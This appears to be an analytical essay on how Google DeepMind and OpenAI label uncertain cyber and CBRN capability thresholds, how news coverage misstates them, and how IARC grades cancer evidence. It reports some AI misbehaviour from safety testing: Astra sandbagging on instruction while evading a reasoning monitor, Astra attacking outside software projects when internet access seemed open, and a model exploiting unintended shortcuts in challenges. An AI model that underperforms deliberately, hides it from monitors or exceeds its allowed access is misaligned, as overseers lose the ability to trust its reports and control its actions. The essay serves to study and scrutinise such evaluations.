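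Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, announced two alerts for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. In cybersecurity, the model attempted 48 challenges covering reconnaissance, building attack tools, using them and staying hidden. It solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in up to 50 attempts. Google DeepMind said Deep Think still met the alert threshold, but entered "CCL not reached" in its results table because the model struggled with the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks.

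The second alert concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach the critical capability level if it gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test. Its long answers were often more detailed, but they didn't consistently get a user past all the difficult steps.

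The decision rested mainly on the model's general ability and the opinions of 15 specialists, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The specialists tried to get the model's help with each stage of an attack, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They judged the uplift over web searches to be substantial in some stages. Google DeepMind published neither their estimates nor the threat models, which it withheld to prevent misuse. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found that the model made mistakes that took expert knowledge to spot.

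For this second alert, the entry in the results table was "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached". Later in the model card, Google DeepMind explained that it had added safeguards, including filters, monitoring with human review, and account bans, because it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the level. Its security against model theft already met its policy's standard for the level, so the precaution did not require stronger security.

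Google DeepMind was confident that Deep Think was below the cybersecurity level, but didn't know whether it was below the CBRN level. Someone told only that the model was "on alert" in both areas wouldn't have known about this difference.

The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* shows how easily coverage can misstate an alert. It reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which reads like a finding that the model had reached a critical capability level. In the next sentence, it reported that the model *may* have reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google DeepMind had said that the model did reach the alert threshold, and that the doubt was about the level above it.

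### The alert that Google DeepMind resolved

In August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level. In November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had withdrawn any of its 2025 precautionary designations on the basis of further evidence, so this is the clearest case of a company revising a precautionary judgment after further analysis, as the word "precautionary" seems to promise.

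It is hard to learn much from it, though, because that clause is the whole explanation. Google DeepMind did not say whether it had run new tests, consulted more specialists or reinterpreted the old results. It had also rewritten the threshold in the meantime. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced on 22 September that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The CBRN level now described uplift to actors with low to medium resources, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This covers more kinds of attacker than before, but it depends on an estimate of harm that outsiders can't see. Google DeepMind did not specify which definition it used to clear Deep Think.

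The new definition also affected the alert. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on parts of LAB-Bench, the public set of biology questions, and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. A reader who followed only the alerts would think the newer model was less dangerous in biology.

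There is some evidence that the lower status was right. Specialists who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it gave minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time. External testers found that it could save time for technically trained users but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for others. Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, probably the one that Hong and colleagues published the following February, but did not report them. Overall, it concluded that its results "do not show evidence" of the uplift that the level describes. It had set out to determine whether it could rule that uplift out, which would have been a stronger conclusion.

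Google DeepMind kept the CBRN safeguards on anyway and again called this a "precautionary approach". In August the company had used the phrase because it didn't know whether Deep Think had reached the level, but in November it applied it to a model it had placed below both the level and the alert threshold. Keeping the safeguards on is sensible, since they already existed and a stronger model was sure to follow, but "precautionary" no longer implies any doubt about the model.

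### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder cyber test

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro was further above the alert threshold than its predecessors. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google DeepMind's experts decided that it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts, so they counted both as solved.

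With only one hard challenge left unsolved, this test could hardly show whether the model had reached the critical capability level. Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the model must get into a network, explore it and break in again further along. Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google DeepMind wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the level.

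The zero is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Even with only 10, there would be 130 attempts in all. If the model had a 5% chance of success each time, the probability of no success at all would be

0.95¹³⁰ ≈ 0.001.

With a 1% chance, it would be about 0.27, so the test could have missed a very unreliable ability.

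But the critical capability level is about uplift, and a model can help a human attacker without completing an attack itself. It might get through four stages and fail at the fifth, where a skilled person could take over. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this problem in August, when it wrote that another of its test suites, which also measures what a model can do on its own, "cannot rule out" the uplift level because people might get help with stages it doesn't cover. The new challenges cover more kinds of attack, but the published result includes only complete successes. How far the model got in each challenge would have been more useful for judging how much it could help a person.

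External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker at hard ones. Google DeepMind considered this consistent with its own findings. The judgment "not reached" is therefore reasonable, but "confirm" is too strong because the results are preliminary and come from a test of a related ability.

### An alert that stays on

The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a record by a site that tracks companies' documents. Google DeepMind again found that the model had not reached the critical capability level. By then the alert had applied to four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

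Google DeepMind gave a verdict each time, but the alert was still poor at showing change. Between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, the number of hard challenges solved rose from 4 to 11, while the public status stayed the same. The company could have marked the improvement by declaring that a critical capability level had been reached, but that would have given its most serious label to a model that failed every complete attack in its tests. The scores and the new set of challenges were more informative than the status.

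Under version 3.1 of the policy, a company can also turn off an alert by moving the alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model's capabilities "remain distant from a CCL". There should be some way to reset the threshold, because an alert that every model triggers is useless. But letting the company decide for itself whether a model is distant creates a risk, and a reader who sees an alert end can't tell whether the model or the threshold changed. With the cyber alert, Google DeepMind took the more informative approach of leaving the alert on while it built a harder test.

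### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added tracked capability levels. These are thresholds below the critical ones, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, explains that an alert is only an early warning, whereas a tracked level describes an ability that the model either has or lacks. When a model reaches a tracked level, the company must assess the remaining risk and take proportionate measures.

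In principle, tracked levels could make a model's status clearer, because Google DeepMind could say that a model has a particular lesser ability instead of only that it is close to a greater one. But it has defined just two, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that together could let a model get around human oversight. It has none for cybersecurity, where the alert had lasted longest.

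The GovAI post welcomed the new levels because they trigger action earlier, but found both definitions unclear. The CBRN definition differs from the one for the critical level only in replacing "severe" harm with "significant" harm, and the policy doesn't explain the boundary between them. The post calls the stealth definition "notably vague". A model reaches that level if it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because uncertainty is part of the threshold, a model can definitely reach it without anyone finding that it could undermine control.

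That definition was not new either. The Gemini 3 Pro report used almost the same words to define a critical capability level, which Google DeepMind labeled exploratory. The April revision moved it down to the tracked category. There is a case for the change, since stealth alone causes no harm and the new category still requires regular risk assessments, including of risky uses inside the company. The change also means that a model with these abilities would have reached a critical capability level in 2025 but not in 2026.

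The post's broader criticism is that the policy relies on internal judgment. The policy allows for outside experts but doesn't specify when the company will involve them or what they will see, and its governance section doesn't specify who can block a release.

### What Helen King meant in July 2026

In July 2026, Google DeepMind launched a program to help governments and researchers detect and respond to biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, as saying that if it were reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". Axios paraphrases her as saying that the threshold has not yet been reached, based on evaluations throughout development.

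She must have meant a critical capability level, probably the CBRN one, since the interview was about biology. Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold a year earlier and several models had reached the cybersecurity one, so she can't have meant an alert threshold. Her statement fits the published record, because Google DeepMind had not yet declared that any model had reached a critical capability level. It had cleared Deep Think, reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the levels, and placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the cyber one.

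Outsiders had few ways to check this. In late July, Google DeepMind's web page on frontier safety listed one full safety report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. A listener could also have taken "not yet reached" to mean there had been no warning, although the cyber alert had been on for more than a year.

King's promise was also simpler than Google's policy. Under version 3.1, the company may release a model that has reached a critical capability level once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it can consider whether rival models with weaker safeguards already offer the same ability. It may skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a small group of trusted testers. Axios reports that expanded access for vetted researchers and governments counts as low-risk.

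### Gemini 4

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It first gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's abilities in that field, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes the summary of the 217-page safety report, in which Google writes that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds are the critical capability levels for cybersecurity and CBRN (for biological information), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards, which Google says it strengthened in response.

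| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert; "CCL not reached" | Alert; "More evaluation needed", later cleared |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert; "CCL not reached" | No alert; "CCL not reached" |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | "Cannot rule out" approaching the level | "Cannot rule out" approaching the level (biology) |

The wording for Argon is new and harder to interpret than the wording for earlier models. The label Google DeepMind defined in 2025 was "cannot rule out *being at*" a level. Argon's wording, "cannot rule out *approaching*", is literally weaker than an ordinary alert, since a model on alert is already close. But Google reported a significant step up in capability and limited who could use the model, which suggests more concern than it had shown about Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz summarizes the finding as "potentially crossing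 key thresholds", which goes further than the sentence he quotes, though it may be what Google meant.

Google's assessment of stealth is doubly uncertain, because Google can't rule out that Argon is approaching a level that is itself defined by what Google can't rule out. In biology, the quoted summary names the critical capability level but not the tracked level below it, so it is unclear whether Google believes Argon has reached the lesser ability. The tracked levels were meant to clarify such cases.

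Mowshowitz found the safety report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and he called its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". He also objected to the growing use of holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgment. He argued that these assessments work if the company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if it doesn't, though he said the three major developers' decisions had seemed reasonable to him so far. Google DeepMind's policy already acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

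On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and again offered it first to selected cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the company had strengthened its safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Carbon, tested without guardrails, scored 88.2% on a benchmark for finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on one for judging whether attackers could exploit them. The article describes the safeguards and the staged release but does not state whether Carbon had reached an alert threshold or a critical capability level.

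## Astra: from cannot rule out to meets the threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra meets the threshold. Google DeepMind and Anthropic explained little when they replaced their own precautionary wording, but OpenAI published test results soon after the change, so outsiders can check how far they support the new wording.

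### The threshold and the three statements

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and turn them into exploits (working methods of using a flaw to break into a system) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have extra defenses. The second condition is that it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

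In its August notice, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used firmer wording, stating that the company had "determined" that the model reaches the level.

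OpenAI has not specified which of the two conditions Astra meets. It tells general readers that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a looser version of the exploit condition. It leaves out "all severity levels" and "critical", and a model that works without step-by-step guidance may still need some human help. Most of the published evidence also concerns exploits.

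### The evidence behind the finding

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the code that fixed it, and must build a working exploit. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score, since Astra may have seen these or similar flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. Even an uncontaminated 100% would not have shown that Astra can find unknown flaws, because the benchmark supplies the flaws. The result therefore does not rule out that Astra meets the threshold, but it does not confirm it either.

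OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest earlier model, while producing far less text. Because Astra could not have memorized these flaws, the test established that it has the skill the public benchmark was meant to measure. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which was closer to what the threshold describes, although the test was built around a single piece of software.

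The strongest evidence came from two long trials against real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 assistant agents at once. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser exploit. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

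These trials could support a finding because they test the dangerous ability almost directly. A model that can't find and exploit unknown flaws will not produce a working exploit against the official release of a browser. OpenAI could also run the trials safely by attacking its own copies of the software, and biology has no equivalent. This difference largely explains why OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra within a month, while its doubts about biology have lasted more than a year.

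Concluding from the trials that Astra meets the threshold still takes judgment. The exploit condition requires "many" critical systems, and the trials covered two. OpenAI did not publish in advance how many systems, or what kinds of success, would be enough. It also didn't date its tests, so it is unclear which results it had by 7 August, when it was already citing expert assessments.

Working exploits have another advantage as evidence, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working exploit. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. There is no evidence that Astra holds back without being told to, but the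 result weakens any claim based on a low score. In the same system card, OpenAI places Astra below High in AI self-improvement, partly because of its low score on a debugging test.

### The same model in biology

In the system card, OpenAI also concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, and says laboratory studies might change that. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four tests for High capability in biology. OpenAI now publishes the pass marks, which it did not do for ChatGPT agent, and most are set at the 80th percentile of expert performance. Astra passed one of the three tests only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, against a pass mark of 80%. This is cautious, since a model that declines to answer may know the answer. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may be too easy for current models.

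However, the chapter opens by stating that OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology. That verb covers both a finding and a precaution, so a reader who stopped there would think OpenAI had established both.

### What outside testers found

The system card includes one set of outside tests of Astra's cyber capability, run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular's tests and OpenAI's own both show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

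| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: flaws in supporting software, nearly all previously unknown | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
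| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In Irregular's tests, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. These results are good independent evidence that Astra can do such work on many kinds of real software, a question OpenAI's two trials could not settle.

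However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Hardening is much of the difference between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A model can reach High by automating attacks on "reasonably" well-defended targets, but both conditions for Critical require success against hardened ones. Irregular's results seem to conflict with those of OpenAI's experts, who reported success against hardened software.

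The two sets of results could both be right. The system card defines neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened", and Irregular may have used the stricter standard. OpenAI's experts also let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total with many assistant agents, which may have been more effort than Irregular's tests allowed. But when OpenAI made its finding, the only evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems came from its own staff. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits to protect users whose software might still have the flaws. This is a good reason, but without that information outsiders can't check how well defended the targets were.

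On 7 August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's work in the system card covers how Astra behaves and how easily people can monitor it, not how well it can attack. In one simulation, the institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade using it. The institute cautions that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so the results may not predict what it would do in a real network.

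### What the precaution triggered

OpenAI took most of the steps its policy attaches to the Critical level before it had found that Astra reached that level. Its August notice lists the following:

- It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
- It began to require isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection of the model's files against theft.
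- It started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, with a security response that could interrupt risky activity.
- It scaled up tests of its safeguards, planned outside testing, and prepared security advice for the testers.

The statement of 18 August describes how the precaution expanded monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is a considerable burden to accept without a finding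 that Astra was Critical, and more than OpenAI had taken on for most of its precautionary High designations.

The September announcement added restrictions on release. Only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and vetted defenders would get more access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorized actions to customers' use of the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

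The confirmed label was not the only reason for these protections. OpenAI needed weeks to build and test them, so it must have started while Astra's status was still in doubt. In August it had already said that it was testing its safeguards to make them suitable for releasing a model with Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published at launch, presents the protections as a response to Astra having met the threshold, which matches the policy's logic but not the order of events.

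### Two causes for the pauses

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, and accounts of Astra often treat these pauses as one. Some followed a July incident that did not involve Astra, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Work OpenAI stopped | Period | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the incident, then restored case by case | Hugging Face |
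| Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face, according to the September statement |
| Work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | The precautionary designation |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | Until 28 August | Higher security requirements, with both causes in the background |

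OpenAI's explanations differ. On 18 August it named both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its changes, without saying which reason led to which pause. It also told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September it wrote that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training systems.

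Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also suggests that the slowdown began before the designation. Earlier in the week of the August announcement, an OpenAI staff member told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The pause in the third row is therefore the only one that clearly resulted from the precautionary designation. It disrupted work, since OpenAI reported a "significant number" of paused workloads 11 days later. But attributing the two-week training pause to the designation would greatly overstate its effect.

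### Did the confirmed label change any obligation?

The confirmed label changed little in Astra's development. OpenAI already required its strictest security controls for Astra because the model "may have" Critical capability. It had also lifted the heaviest restriction on its research when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the threshold.

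The 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. It is unclear whether this halt ever took effect for Astra. On 7 August OpenAI stopped only the work that failed to meet its new controls, and other work with Astra continued. OpenAI may have considered the list of controls a sufficient specification, which would have ended the halt almost as soon as it began. Or it may have thought that the requirement doesn't apply to a model that only might be Critical. It did not explain which. By 1 September the question no longer mattered in practice, because OpenAI announced in the same document that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

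The order of events also shows a weakness in precautionary designations. A company could delay its finding until the safeguards are ready, to avoid admitting that it was developing a model it knew to be Critical without them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and 25 days is a short time for such tests. But the dates are as consistent with a deliberate delay as with the safeguards and tests taking about equally long.

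The label did settle some open questions. While OpenAI could only say "cannot rule out", better tests could have cleared Astra and lifted the restrictions. Now that Astra has been found to meet the threshold, OpenAI can release its full abilities only by improving the safeguards. A confirmed label also leaves less room for a dispute like the one over whether GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, needed internal safeguards against misalignment. For Astra, OpenAI accepted that the model's cyber capability and its "ability to act autonomously" together made internal safeguards compulsory. If OpenAI failed to apply them, it could not defend itself under California's SB 53 by claiming it was unclear whether the rule applied.

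### How the press worded the two announcements

The first headlines mostly conveyed the uncertainty or didn't mention the threshold. The Indian news agency ANI ran *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), and the headline of Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* continues that the model "could reach" the threshold. Help Net Security put "potential" in its headline. Axios, which had the story first, mentioned neither the level nor the uncertainty in its headline, but opened the article with "cannot rule out". It then called this "a designation", which is accurate if the reader knows that a company can designate a model without finding that it meets the threshold.

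News coverage began to drop the doubt about Astra after OpenAI's statement of 18 August, although the company reported nothing new about the model's status. Fortune wrote that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. The next day's headlines disagreed about whether the threshold had been reached. eWeek published *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), while Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, placed the model just below it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* stayed closest to OpenAI's wording, with "could possess".

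OpenAI's wording made the mistake easy. The title of its statement refers to "an era of cyber-critical capabilities", which implies that such capabilities had arrived. In the text, OpenAI writes that "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". A reporter who shortens that sentence is likely to keep "determined" and drop "may", and so report a finding that OpenAI did not make for another two weeks.

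OpenAI's September designation no longer carried a qualifier that the press could omit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* correctly describes Astra as the first model OpenAI has designated as reaching the threshold, and adds that in August it only "could" have met it. But the article later calls this the first time "any model" has posed a critical risk, while OpenAI's designations cover only the models it has assessed under its own policy. The article also refers to risk, whereas OpenAI's label describes capability. A company can reduce the risk a model poses by limiting who may use it, even if the model's capability stays the same.

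Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) was accurate when it appeared on 10 September. Three weeks earlier, eWeek had run an almost identical headline when it was not yet true. A reader who saw only those two headlines could not have known that OpenAI had changed its position in between. Most headlines kept the "cannot rule out" qualifier for the first few days, but they had stopped using it reliably even before OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

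### The designation since September

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its advanced cyber functions restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that general users could use it to review code for security but not to create exploits. OpenAI returned to precautionary wording for the rest of the model family on 22 September, when it wrote in an addition to the system card that it was "treating" two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

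On 5 November OpenAI gave the Critical label to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber. Atom Heart Magazine's Italian article *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a variant of Astra for authorized security work, available only to approved users. In Irregular's tests, the new model solved all 11 long attack scenarios at least once, while Astra solved 8. On a larger version of the test with real software and hardware, it solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. Irregular again saw no success against fully hardened targets, and the new model completed none of the 15 hardest challenges, so the main gap in the outside evidence remained two months after the finding.

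In December the UK AI Security Institute published a test that bears more directly on the condition about whole attacks. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Astra's 11 straight successes are strong evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeded only 76% of the time would have about a 5% chance of matching them (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

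The institute concluded that both models can break into a hardened network of this kind on their own. This is the first independent support for OpenAI's claim about hardened targets. However, because of a setup mistake, the models began further inside the network than the researchers had intended, although without login details, so the test skipped part of an attack that the threshold describes as "end-to-end". The test also had no security staff trying to stop the intruder.

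UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report, adds that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, on a simulated network that was smaller and simpler than a real one. The institute still thought its results were more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network was probably better protected than many real company networks.

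GPT-6.2 Astra had been publicly available for two weeks by then. The public version had stricter limits than the tested one and separate checks for access to cyber functions. Neither article mentions whether OpenAI had designated Astra Critical. In the test, it did at least as well as the model that OpenAI had designated Critical.

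## How other fields mark uncertain classifications

Within 25 days, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding about Astra, and by then part of the press had already stopped reporting the difference between the two. For decades, cancer researchers, weather forecasters and climate scientists have published labels that show how certain a judgment is, and researchers have tested how readers interpret some of them. Trade law goes further and attaches duties to an uncertain judgment.

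### Cancer hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, asks panels of outside scientists whether chemicals, viruses, drinks, occupations and other "agents" can cause cancer. The panel places each agent in Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans"), Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic"), Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic") or Group 3 ("not classifiable").

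Panels weigh studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent acts inside the body. They call the human evidence "sufficient" when it establishes that the agent causes cancer, and "limited" when a causal link is credible but they can't exclude other explanations. A poster by Schubauer-Berigan (2019), *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs*, sets out how the grades combine under the current rules. In simplified form, they are:

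| Group | Evidence that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people |
| 2A, probably | Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B, possibly | Only one of those three |
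| 3, not classifiable | Everything else, including sufficient evidence in animals when strong evidence shows that the mechanism does not operate in humans |

IARC's groups grade how strong the evidence is that an agent is a cancer hazard, meaning that it is capable of causing cancer. They do not measure how many people the agent makes ill, or its cancer risk, which IARC defines as the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. A Group 1 agent may cause few cancers because it is a weak cause or because few people encounter it, and a Group 2B agent may turn out to be a strong cause that nobody has studied well.

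IARC kept coffee in Group 2B for 25 years. According to its *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018), the 1991 panel had some 20 case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. These studies gave limited evidence that coffee causes bladder cancer, and the animal evidence was inadequate. Group 2B requires one of three kinds of evidence, so the limited human evidence was enough.

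Dana Loomis, deputy head of the IARC program, told CURE in *Coffee Not a Carcinogen But May Still Be Too Hot to Handle* that many of the studies had recruited hospital patients. People in hospital with another illness may have cut down on coffee because of it, which would make the cancer patients look like heavy coffee drinkers by comparison. Coffee drinkers have also tended to smoke more than other people, and smoking causes bladder cancer.

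In May 2016 a new panel of 23 scientists reviewed a much larger set of studies, which Loomis said were also of better quality. IARC (2016) announced that the panel had found "no conclusive evidence" that drinking coffee causes cancer, and coffee moved to Group 3. IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2016) explains how this "downgrade" was possible. The 1991 panel had considered a causal link credible but could not exclude bias and confounding, the influence of a third factor such as smoking. The label reflected that doubt, and better studies did much to resolve it. The 2016 panel also saw reduced risks of cancers of the liver and the lining of the uterus. For more than 20 other cancers, the evidence was inadequate for any conclusion.

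Still, it took 25 years, and no rule required it sooner. IARC chooses which agents to evaluate from an agenda it draws up with an advisory group every five years, and an agent that never gets onto the agenda keeps its old classification.

IARC's public list gives each agent's present group but doesn't count moves, so it doesn't show how often agents leave a group. Group 2B holds more than 300 agents, more than Groups 1 and 2A combined, and most of the agents placed there have stayed. The others have moved in both directions. In 1999 IARC moved the sweetener saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 because the mechanism by which it had caused bladder tumors in rats doesn't operate in people. In 2023 it moved PFOA, an industrial chemical long used to make non-stick coatings, from Group 2B straight to Group 1. According to Alberta Farmer Express' *Can coffee cause cancer*, the Coffee Association of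 Canada wrote in a press release that it believed coffee was the first agent whose classification IARC had "completely turned" around, but saccharin had made the same move 17 years earlier.

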